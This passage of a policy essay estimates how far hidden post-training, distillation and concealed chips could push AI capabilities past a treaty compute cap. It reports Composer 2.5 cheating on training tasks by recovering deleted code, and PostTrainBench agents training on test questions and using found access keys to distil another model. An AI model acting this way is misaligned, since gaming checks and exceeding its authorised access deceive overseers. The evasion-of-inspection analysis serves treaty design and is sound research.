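Researchers can also skip the conversion into compute and measure how well the best post-trained models perform at a given amount of pretraining. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used scores from about 7,000 model versions to estimate, for each amount of pretraining compute, the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed. This is more useful to a treaty than an average because a hidden project would be aiming for the top of the range.

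At 10^24 FLOP, the cap that MIRI proposes, the estimated scores are 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 54% on hard competition mathematics, 56% on MMLU-Pro (a broad test of knowledge) and 42% on graduate-level science questions. Base models already came close to the top scores on MMLU-Pro but fell far short of them in mathematics and instruction following. Post-training therefore adds little knowledge, and a state seeking a model with more expert knowledge would probably gain less from secret training than one seeking better reasoning.

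The top scores for a given amount of pretraining were fairly stable over time on four of the six benchmarks, but in mathematics they kept rising. Zhang and colleagues also estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters went from 3% to 94% on the mathematics problems over the period of the data, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Longer pretraining probably explains part of both increases. Still, a model of that size reaches 10^24 FLOP only after processing about 13 trillion tokens, so MIRI's cap would permit quite capable ones. Among the newest models, the progress in mathematics was mostly at the high end of pretraining compute, which is some evidence that G is smaller for models under a low cap.

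### Narrow and general gains

A narrow gain improves performance on one kind of task, as with Toolformer's arithmetic, while a general gain improves it on many. The largest measured gains are narrow. General gains resemble the effect of more pretraining, so they fit the formula better. But narrow gains may be more dangerous in a treaty setting, because a hidden project may need only one dangerous ability and can concentrate all its training on it.

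Whether a figure can serve as G also depends on its baseline. Orca's gain qualifies because it was measured against ChatGPT, which had already received ordinary post-training. The gain from reasoning training would have qualified in 2024. Drafters who set a cap just before o1 appeared would have needed a margin of about a factor of 10 for a gain they had never observed. Leading developers now use reasoning training routinely, so a danger point estimated from current models already includes that gain.

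| Source of the gain | Breadth | Measured gain in compute | Could it enter a treaty calculation now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use (Toolformer) | Narrow | Over 20 for facts, arithmetic and dates; about 1 for translation | No, because tools are now ordinary |
| Instruction training (InstructGPT) | Narrow | Over 3,900 in judges' preferences; 1 on many tests | No, because it is now ordinary |
| Learning from a teacher (Orca) | General | About 10 | Yes, if the project has a stronger model's answers |
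| Reasoning training (Epoch AI) | Fairly general, strongest in mathematics | About 10, with a range of 1 to 100 | Only if the danger point assumes models without it |
| OpenAI's post-training of GPT-4 (METR) | General, across agent tasks | About 10, by rough conversion | No, because it is ordinary |
| Further work on GPT-4 (METR) | General, across agent tasks | About 2, by rough conversion; possibly 1 | Yes, as a low estimate |
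| Better scaffolds (Vats and Golev; Gundlach and colleagues) | Varies by model and task | None; running costs differ by up to 40 or 100 times | No, because the unit is running cost |

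## How reinforcement learning gains grow with compute

Epoch AI's estimate of a roughly tenfold gain from reasoning training reflects the amount of reinforcement learning (RL) that companies had done by early 2025. A hidden project could do more RL than that. If extra RL keeps improving a model, the worst-case gain G depends on how many chips the project has. But if there is a limit to how much RL can improve each base model, drafters could in principle choose a margin that is large enough for a project of any size.

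### One training step

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 chip-hours on RL experiments. In their standard set-up, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. One step goes as follows:

1. Copies of the model write 16 answers to each of 48 problems, which makes 768 answers. Each can contain about 12,000 tokens of reasoning and 2,000 of solution.
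2. A program marks the answers, and the algorithm turns the marks into advantages, much as in DeepSeek's method.
3. For every token in every answer, the algorithm works out which small change to the parameters would make that token more probable. It multiplies the change by the answer's advantage, averages over the batch and adjusts the parameters slightly.
4. The copies receive the new parameters and write the next batch.

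Step 3 gives every token in an answer the same credit. If the model makes a mistake halfway through and then recovers, the algorithm reinforces the mistake along with the recovery. The useful tokens stand out only over many answers, which is one reason RL takes thousands of steps.

The copies keep writing while the parameters change, so some answers come from a version of the model up to eight steps old. To correct for this, the algorithm multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of its new probability to its old one, up to a fixed limit. If a token's probability was 0.2 when the model wrote it and is 0.3 now, the token gets a weight of 1.5.

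In a typical run, 64 of the 80 chips generated answers and 16 updated the parameters, so most of the hardware was doing the same job as hardware that serves a model's users.

RL also runs out of useful problems as the model improves. The model learns as little from a problem it always gets right as from one it always gets wrong, so Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped each problem once the model solved it at least 90% of the time. To keep training, a project needs a supply of harder problems with checkable answers.

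They report that RL for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version of R1 that DeepSeek trained with RL alone, took 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. At typical training efficiency, that is 1 to 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Epoch AI's figure for R1, 6 × 10^23 FLOP, is several times higher, but it rests on an estimate of how many tokens the model generated, so the figure based on chip-hours is probably more accurate. RL compute has grown since then. OpenAI increased it more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

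### The fitted curve

Khatri and colleagues measured progress by the pass rate, the average share of correct answers on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They fitted it with an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R0 + (A − R0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for RL and R0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the pass rate the model would approach with unlimited RL. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

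Suppose R0 is 0.25, A is 0.65, C_mid is 10,000 chip-hours and B is 2, close to the value they found for their best method. The pass rate is then 0.45 after 10,000 chip-hours, 0.61 after 30,000 and 0.646 after 100,000, so the last 70,000 add less than four percentage points.

To test the curve, they fitted it to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run and then continued the run to 100,000. The fit predicted a ceiling of 0.645, and the run leveled off at about 0.65. Three repeat runs at a smaller scale suggest an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling. A larger model also followed the curve fitted to its first 16,000 chip-hours when its run continued to 45,000. Both predictions were good, but they extended only two to three times beyond the data used for the fit, while a treaty's drafters might have to predict the result of ten or a hundred times more RL than anyone has published.

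The fitted ceiling needs careful interpretation, because a pass rate cannot exceed 1 and the formula assumes a ceiling. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same 50,000 hours, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. The better evidence for a ceiling is therefore that the run flattened well below 1, which is true whichever curve one fits.

The ceiling depends on the training method as well as the base model. Computing the model's last layer more precisely raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 by removing small mismatches between the chips that generate answers and the chips that train the model. Longer answers and larger batches raised it too. A team that had measured the ceiling before the precision fix would have underestimated what the same base model could do. An apparent plateau may also be temporary. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement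 Learning?* (2026) reports that a model whose progress seemed to have stopped went from 30% to 41% after a further 2,000 steps at a constant learning rate. Drafters should treat any measured ceiling as a lower bound on what a hidden project could reach with later methods.

### Later scaling studies

Research in 2026 extended the predictions to larger increases in compute but did not settle whether there is a ceiling. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) predicted the results of runs with up to 100 times more compute, extrapolating much further than the 2025 study. However, its models learned to play two computer games and were not language models, so the result mainly shows that RL can be predictable over that range.

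Shen and colleagues, whose chess experiments supported pretraining as a proxy for capability, combined both stages of training in one formula:

pass rate = f(pretraining loss) + g × (log10 of RL compute − log10 of a reference amount)

The first term is a model's level at the reference amount of RL, and g is the gain from each tenfold increase. The formula has no ceiling, but Shen and colleagues derived it as an approximation to the S-shaped curve because most of their runs ended before levelling off. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so gains that are steady over the observed range could still level off at higher compute.

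In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) derived both shapes as local approximations of a single mathematical model of RL. They also found that prediction accuracy varied with the training problems and the subject of the test. A curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted mainly to mathematics may therefore be poor at predicting gains in hacking or laboratory work.

### Whether RL adds abilities or brings them out

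It would make sense for the base model to set a ceiling on RL's gains if RL could only bring out what the model can already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for this view using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 1 − 0.99^256, or about 92%, chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@k with a large k comes closer to measuring what the model can do at all.

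They compared base and RL-trained models in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. For coding and vision, the "base" model had already been fine-tuned. The RL-trained models solved more problems with few attempts per problem, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. With 128 attempts at one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more than its RL-trained version. In another experiment, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during RL, while the share solved within 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

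A simple example shows how both can happen. Suppose a base model solves problem X 30% of the time and problem Y 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, and in 256 attempts it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises the success rate on X to 90% but stops the model from using the approach that Y needs, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@256 falls to 50%.

Base models can reach correct answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the rarest successes. In an easy set of problems, the base model solved 25 less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of those, at least one answer had valid reasoning. They also found that the base model gave a high probability to an RL-trained model's answers, although they checked this on only two problems. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* similarly reports that, within 64 attempts, a small base model solved all 29 problems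 that RL appeared to have taught it.

The best-known evidence on the other side is *ProRL*, in which Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on mixed reasoning tasks. According to Khatri and colleagues, this longer training uncovered solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) adds that the model's abilities kept expanding on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks but levelled off on others.

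Agents may benefit more from RL than models that answer in one go. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a model with 7 billion parameters to use a search tool. They tested it on 100 questions that required two searches in sequence, such as finding the director of a film and then the director's nationality. The RL-trained model solved 81 of them at least once in 64 attempts, and the base model solved 77. The RL-trained model solved five questions that the base model did not, and failed one that the base model solved.

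These numbers are very small. On mathematics problems, which were not part of the training, each of the same two models solved three problems that the other didn't, presumably by chance, so a gain of five is weak evidence of a new ability. The comparison with imitation is more convincing. Zhai and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on worked examples for the same training questions. The RL-trained model solved nine two-search questions that the fine-tuned model never solved, while the fine-tuned model solved one that the RL-trained model never solved.

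Cheng and colleagues found both patterns in a single model. After RL on mathematics, a 14-billion-parameter model usually solved fewer mathematics problems than before when given 1,024 attempts at each. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the base model rarely solved, the success rate rose from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. Adding coding problems to the training data reversed the effect on a coding test.

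Their explanation is that RL changes how often a model uses each of its strategies. If the right strategy comes up once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who makes 1,024 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it. If RL raises its frequency to 1%, the tester will almost certainly see it. The ability looks new although RL only made an existing strategy more common. In a sample of 240 questions, about 13% of the RL-trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear among 16 answers from the base model. However, 16 attempts are far too few to show that the base model lacked the strategy.

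I think this resolves much of the dispute, because "the base model could already do it" has no definite meaning until someone specifies the number of attempts. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random text would eventually contain the right answer. The remaining disagreement is empirical and concerns longer runs and more complex tasks. The case for pure elicitation comes largely from short runs on self-contained problems, but treaty drafters worry more about agents that work through many steps.

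### What each answer implies for a cap

If RL only makes existing abilities reliable, G is finite and testers can estimate a bound on it. They could give a permitted base model hundreds of attempts at a dangerous task and assume that, if it succeeds even once, a hidden project will make it succeed routinely. The allowance would have to be large, because existing RL methods leave much of the base model's potential unused. In tests by Yue and colleagues, RL-trained models scored more than 40 percentage points lower with one attempt than their base model did with 256.

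Long tasks weaken this bound. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a base model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. It completes the whole task in 0.08% of attempts, so a tester who makes 256 attempts has less than a one-in-five chance of seeing a success. If RL raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model completes the task 36% of the time. The base model could already do each step most of the time, but the tester would probably have concluded that it could not do the task.

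If RL can create new abilities, tests of the base model provide no bound. A finite margin is still possible, because a hidden project has finite compute. If each tenfold increase in RL compute produces a similar gain, drafters can estimate the largest run that the project could conceal and set G accordingly. But the margin depends on how well the treaty limits and monitors chips, and it has to grow if the hidden supply of chips grows.

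Neither answer covers distillation. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was given. A project with a stronger model's outputs can therefore exceed a limit that RL cannot.

### Whether weaker base models gain less

A low cap would be more effective if weak models also gained less from RL, and most of the evidence suggests that they do. Khatri and colleagues compared their 8-billion-parameter model with Llama 4 Scout, a much larger mixture of experts. Scout had a far higher ceiling, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the RL compute. A hidden project that starts from a smaller model would therefore need more compute for each improvement and level off at a lower performance.

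In the chess experiments, the best share of compute to give RL also grew with the total budget. Shen and colleagues estimate that it rises from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for those with 680 million. With a small budget, RL could not make up for weak pretraining.

The AI coding company Cursor reports a similar pattern in its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). Cursor gave three versions of a 30-billion-parameter model different amounts of extra pretraining on code, followed by identical RL. The versions with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after it. Three versions of one model are a small sample, but they are much closer to practical systems than chess models are.

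The relationship doesn't necessarily hold for every task, as the earlier comparison of models with 1 and 4 billion parameters showed. Cheng and colleagues saw the largest increases in pass@1024 on tasks where the base model had rarely succeeded. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, offers a way to reconcile these results: RL improves reliability on tasks where a model already succeeds and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. On tasks far beyond that edge, the model rarely earns a reward to learn from.

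For a treaty, this would mean that G shrinks as the cap falls, so using a value of G measured on strong models would make a low cap stricter than necessary. Nobody has tested this for a dangerous ability.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor also started from another developer's model when it built Composer 2, released in March 2026. The base was Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users noticed references to it. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot welcomed the use of its model and said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership.

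Cursor first continued pretraining on a large amount of text, mostly code, then applied RL in simulated versions of its product. It reports scores of 61.7 on Terminal-Bench and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, two public tests of programming agents, and describes them as comparable to those of the best systems at the time. Both average performance and the best of several attempts improved during RL. Cursor takes this as a sign that RL was widening the range of problems the model could solve, contrary to what Yue and colleagues found.

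Composer 2.5 followed in May 2026 and started from the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint. During the run, the model began to solve most of its training problems, so Cursor selected and created harder ones. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as before. In one type of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model has to rebuild it so that the program's tests pass. Cursor acknowledges in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that the model sometimes cheated, for example by recovering deleted code from a leftover file, so gains in reward can overstate gains in ability.

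Independent tests nevertheless put Composer 2.5 close to the leading models of the time. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Composer 2.5 scored 63 on a coding index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 67 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at high reasoning settings. Cursor built two successive releases on the same base model, and the second was better, so the first had not reached the base model's ceiling.

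This post-training took a lot of compute, however. According to eWeek, Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the base model, so Cursor's own training took about three times as much compute as the base. *Model Drop* (handyai, 2026) puts Cursor's share for Composer 2.5 at 85%, or nearly six times the base.

Neither figure comes with a FLOP count, but a rough estimate is possible. If Moonshot used 15 trillion tokens, about as many as DeepSeek used for V3, training the base model took 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Cursor's contribution to Composer 2 would then be around 9 × 10^24 FLOP, nine times MIRI's proposed cap on all training. Some of that compute went to continued pretraining, but Cursor has not published how much.

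The Composer models are therefore good evidence that a permitted base model can reach near-frontier results in one field. They are weak evidence that a small hidden project could do it, because a state that copied Cursor's approach would need to hide more compute than it took to train the base model.

Cursor has since moved to larger base models. When it released Composer 2.5, it was already training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. In July 2026, SpaceXAI launched Grok 4.5, the first model it trained with Cursor (Moon, 2026, *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help*), and SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August. The decision to train a new model suggests that Cursor expected more from new pretraining than from further RL on Kimi K2.5, though it may simply have wanted to stop relying on a competitor's model.

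## What a hidden project could obtain

Cursor could rent as many chips as it was willing to pay for, while a hidden project has only the chips that a state can hide from inspectors. The worst-case gain G depends on that supply, which models the project can start from, whether it has a stronger model to learn from, and how skilled its staff are. The worst case for a team with 16 chips is therefore very different from the worst case for a state programme with a million.

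### What a given number of chips can do

In 8-bit arithmetic an H100 is twice as fast as in the 16-bit format, at about 1,980 trillion operations per second. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. One chip then does

1,980 × 10^12 × 0.5 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP per day.

Their draft counts every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can't make a training run look smaller by switching to the faster format.

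Sixteen H100s, the most that the draft would leave unmonitored in one group, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^23 in about 73 days. A thousand chips reach 10^24 in about 12 days but need over three years for 10^26. The same arithmetic gives the following times for other cases:

| Hidden chips (H100-equivalents) | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
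|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years | 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 3.2 years | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | 12 days | 4 months | 3.2 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1.2 days | 12 days | 4 months |
| 1,500,000 | 11 minutes | 2 hours | 19 hours | 8 days |

Real projects would be somewhat slower, especially in reinforcement learning (RL), where most chips are generating answers and seldom run near peak speed. The 100,000 chip-hours of RL behind DeepSeek-R1-Zero would take 1,000 chips about four days and 16 chips about 260 days, though 16 chips have too little memory to train a model of that size by the usual methods. Cursor's share of the compute for Composer 2, roughly 9 × 10^24 FLOP, would take 1,000 chips about three and a half months.

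### When a permitted model helps

A hidden project that starts from a permitted model saves at most the compute used to pretrain that model. For a project with 1,000 chips, that is 12 days of computing if the model was trained at a cap of 10^24 FLOP, and more than three years if the cap was 10^26 FLOP. Without the larger saving, the project might not be worth starting.

A low cap achieves less if a hidden project can pretrain its own model. In a year, 1,000 chips can do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the cap is 10^24, the project can spend half the year pretraining a model with 15 times the compute of any permitted one, and the other half on post-training. Lowering the cap to 10^23 would hardly slow it down. Without a permitted model to start from, the project would have to gather its own data and solve its own engineering problems, but a state could probably do both.

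Both the cap and the compute used for the largest model that the project could pretrain by itself therefore have to stay below the danger point after being multiplied by G and by algorithmic progress. Suppose the danger point is 10^27 FLOP and G is 10, leaving out algorithmic progress. A cap just under 10^26 FLOP is then safe against a project with 1,000 chips, which could pretrain a model of only 3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year. A project with 100,000 chips could pretrain a model at the danger point in four months, whatever the cap is.

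Scarce chips also reduce G itself, because post-training a larger model takes more compute per token. If RL for a model pretrained with 10^26 FLOP took the same 3.75% share of compute as it did for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, it would take 1,000 chips about six weeks and 16 chips seven and a half years. A very small project would have to use methods that need less compute, such as fine-tuning on a modest number of examples.

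The margin for hidden post-training matters most when the cap is high and the project has little hidden compute, but enough for the training. When hidden compute is plentiful, the treaty depends much more on finding the chips.

### How many chips a state could hide

*AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026) is a scenario in which forecasters set out the agreement they would like the United States and China to reach. It estimates that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that the United States carries out its own part competently.

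The scenario has about 200 million H100-equivalents in the world at the start of 2029, so the interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million. The median is about 1.5 million, enough in principle to pretrain a model with 10^27 FLOP in eight days, but this figure doesn't account for detection. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 H100-equivalents at about 10 megawatts. At that ratio, 1.5 million would draw 1.5 gigawatts, although newer chips need less power for the same capacity. Running such a project in secret is much harder than keeping its chips off an inventory. In the branch of the scenario where China runs a covert project, it has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, enough to reach 10^27 FLOP in a little over three weeks.

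The forecasters nevertheless expect a hidden project to progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to the scenario, reports their calculation that a project with 1.5% of the world's compute would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems build better AI systems. The project would be slow mainly because it would have such a small share of the compute that drives progress. This is reassuring only if the treaty's sole aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion. Much less progress might be enough for AI to give dangerous help with designing a biological weapon, and a project with 500,000 chips might reach that point in its first month.

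Koopmanschap and Barten approach the question using public records. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and had traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Another 1.12 million were in China, and the remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million chips, or about 5%, unaccounted for. This is well above the range in *AI 2040*, but it relies on open sources, and intelligence agencies should do better. However, knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres, which covered only the most visible sites, accounted for 15% of the chips.

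The size of each site matters as well as the total. Scher and colleagues consider data centres with 100,000 chips easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy, but are unsure about those with 1,000. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites are mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them. That figure rests on a single analysis of satellite images. If a state does try to hide them, they cannot rule out sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents going undetected. In a year, one such site could perform between 3 × 10^26 and 3 × 10^27 FLOP, far more than was used to train DeepSeek-V3.

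Epoch AI estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about 3% of the world's stock at the time, twice the top of the range in *AI 2040*. However, the smugglers were evading American export controls, not a treaty under which inspectors from both countries search for chips, and the chips presumably went to many separate buyers rather than to one project. The comparison mainly shows how much the estimate in *AI 2040* depends on its assumption of competent enforcement.

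Ordinary computers are unlikely to add much to a hidden project's compute. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run spread across separate locations has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and it used specialised AI chips. The article also cites an estimate from *AI 2040* that training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers.

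### Access to parameters

A cap affects only models trained after it takes effect, but a hidden project can also start from an older one. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many are open-weight, and nobody can recall the parameters once people have downloaded them. One example is OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, released in 2025, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

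Drafters who ignore existing open-weight models may choose a margin that offers no protection. Suppose the danger point is 10^26 FLOP and G is 30. The formula gives a cap of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, but a project that starts from gpt-oss-120B ends up with the equivalent of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above the danger point. Lowering the cap would not help, because the model already exists. The treaty would have to prevent the post-training by limiting or monitoring chips.

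A treaty can allow developers to publish the parameters of future models or require them to keep the parameters in guarded facilities. *AI 2040* would require companies to share their algorithms but recommends against publishing the parameters of frontier models, both because covert projects could use them and because anyone who holds them can easily remove a model's training to refuse dangerous requests.

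Under the plan, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, both countries would move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors can visit. Guards would search people for storage devices, and the network connection would be so slow that copying a model's parameters over it would take decades. At one byte per parameter, copying DeepSeek-V3 over 20 years requires about one kilobyte per second, which is equivalent to a few hundred tokens of text per second. A data centre that serves the public has to send out far more. The limit would rise in proportion to the model's size, but a busy commercial service would probably still need other protection, such as checks on what leaves the building.

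If custody worked perfectly, a guarded model would need no margin for hidden post-training. With a danger point of 10^27 FLOP and a G of 10, developers could publish models of up to 10^26 FLOP and keep larger ones under guard. A treaty could therefore set a lower cap for open-weight models than for guarded ones. The safe gap between the two caps depends on the chance of theft, which is hard to estimate when the thief may be a state. A government could also seize a data centre on its own territory, but the foreign auditors would notice, so the project would no longer be hidden.

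### Learning from a stronger model

A hidden project can train its own model on the answers of a stronger model, which users receive even when the developer guards the model's parameters. In this process, called distillation, the project sends many questions to the stronger model (the teacher) and collects the replies, preferably with the reasoning written out. It discards replies that fail a check and fine-tunes its own model (the student) on the rest.

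This takes far less compute than RL because the student does not have to find good answers by trial and error. Suppose a project collects a million answers of 5,000 tokens each and runs a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 through them once. By the rule of thumb for training compute, that takes

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^9) ≈ 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about 310 chip-hours, compared with 100,000 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero's RL. The student may not end up as capable as it would after RL, but even a very small project could afford the training. Distillation also works on problems that the student always gets wrong, from which RL learns nothing.

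How much a student can gain depends on how far ahead the teacher is. If imitation brings the student at most to the teacher's level, and both were trained equally efficiently, the compute gain cannot exceed the ratio of the teacher's training compute to the student's. That limit is 100 for a student trained at 10^24 FLOP and a teacher trained at 10^26. Students usually fall well short of it, and the one measured gain in the 2023 survey of post-training techniques, for Orca, was about 10. But if a treaty lowers the cap for new models to 10^23 and leaves the old teachers in service, the limit rises to 1,000. A lower cap can therefore increase G through imitation, although there is also evidence that weaker base models gain less from RL, which would reduce G.

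A treaty may well leave stronger models in use for a hidden project to distil. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues stops new large training runs but preserves access to existing AI applications. If a stronger model is open-weight, the project can train it directly and has little need to distil it. Distillation therefore adds most when the strongest models are available only as a service. Their developers can train them to refuse dangerous questions, but a project could still copy their general reasoning or programming ability and add the dangerous skill later with RL.

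Distillation across borders is already a political issue. American legislators have accused China of using fraud on an industrial scale to extract capabilities from American AI developers. Distillation is a common technique, and developers also use it on their own models, as DeepSeek did for V3. Treaty drafters cannot tell from the accusation how much the Chinese models gained.

There is also some evidence of military interest. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents from China's armed forces and finds that the armed forces are buying models distilled from American ones or trained on American compute. A treaty could reduce the gain from distillation by requiring that the strongest models be withdrawn or by restricting who may use them, but a hidden project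 would keep any model outputs it had already collected.

### Skill

Chips and models are of little use to a hidden project without people skilled in post-training. A worst-case estimate assumes an expert team. A large state could probably assemble one, though perhaps not one as good as those at the best companies. AI agents may make this gap matter less by doing the post-training themselves.

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI agents can post-train language models. Each agent was given a base model of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, a target test, internet access and ten hours on one H100. It received no starter code or training data and had to work without human help. The benchmark used four base models and seven tests, covering mathematics, science, programming, tool use, creative writing and health advice. If a second AI system judged that an agent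 had cheated, the run received the base model's score.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to make a small Google model better at writing Python functions. It found a public dataset, filtered out examples that resembled the test questions, and started training. The training timed out after nearly six hours, so the agent cut the data to a tenth and tried again. The model's score rose from 0 to 37%, and the agent's own usage cost $4.62.

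In March 2026, the base models post-trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, reached a weighted average of 23.2%. The developers' own post-trained versions of the same models scored 51.1%. The base models scored 7.5% without examples and 18.1% with a few solved problems in the prompt, so much of the agents' apparent gain may have come from teaching the models to answer in the expected format.

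However, the average is a poor guide to what a hidden project could do. As Epoch AI points out, it reflects broad competence at post-training, whereas a hidden project may need only one ability. On single tasks, agents sometimes beat the developers. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on a test of calling software functions correctly, while Google's own version scored 67%. An agent also trained another small model, SmolLM3-3B, to score 91% on that test, compared with 84% for the official version. The agents could focus on the test alone, while companies train their models to do many things at once.

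Each agent also had only ten chip-hours, while the developers' own post-training took thousands, so the gap between 23% and 51% is partly due to compute. A hidden project with 1,000 chips would have 24,000 chip-hours every day. But training large models on many chips causes problems that don't arise on a single chip, such as the small numerical mismatches that lowered the performance ceiling in the RL experiments by Khatri and colleagues. PostTrainBench does not test whether agents can solve these problems.

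Rank and colleagues caught some agents breaking the rules by training on test questions, downloading models that others had already post-trained, and using access keys they had found to generate training data from another model, which amounts to unauthorised distillation. A project that relied on such agents would have to check their results carefully, since a model trained on the test questions may be no better at the real task.

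Scores on *PostTrainBench* are rising quickly. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, scored 9.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, released two months later, scored 17.1%. A later summary of the benchmark puts the leading agents at about 28%. By June 2026, LLM Stats listed MiniMax M3 at 37.1%, and developers have since released considerably stronger models. MiniMax M3 is open-weight, so a hidden project could run it on its own chips, where no company could refuse the work or notice it. Drafters who expect a treaty to last several years should not count on a shortage of skilled people to keep G low.

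## Testing how far a permitted model can be pushed

Most of the gains measured so far come from harmless tests such as mathematics and coding. A treaty body could get closer to the worst-case gain G by taking a permitted model and trying to raise its dangerous abilities itself. It could proceed like this:

1. Train the finished model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and measure its score on a test of the dangerous ability.
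2. Let an expert team raise the score as far as it can with further training, tools and more computation per answer.
3. Estimate how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same score.

Suppose ordinary models that don't refuse score 40% at 10^24 FLOP and 52% at 10^25, and the team raises a 10^24 model's score from 40% to 49%. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, that 9-point gain is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(9/12), so G is about 6.

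Step 1 matters because a model that refuses to answer scores close to zero regardless of its capabilities. If the team counted the removal of refusals as part of the gain, G would be very large and mean little. Drafters should also estimate the danger point from models without refusals, so that the two numbers are consistent.

The team would need tight security, since a successful test creates the kind of model that the treaty exists to prevent.

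### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it released the open-weight model gpt-oss-120B in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers of earlier open-weight models had reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, but that this reveals little about what an attacker could turn the model into. They imagined an attacker with expert staff, good equipment for reinforcement learning (RL) and perhaps seven figures in dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. A small hidden project that starts from a permitted model would have much the same resources and limits.

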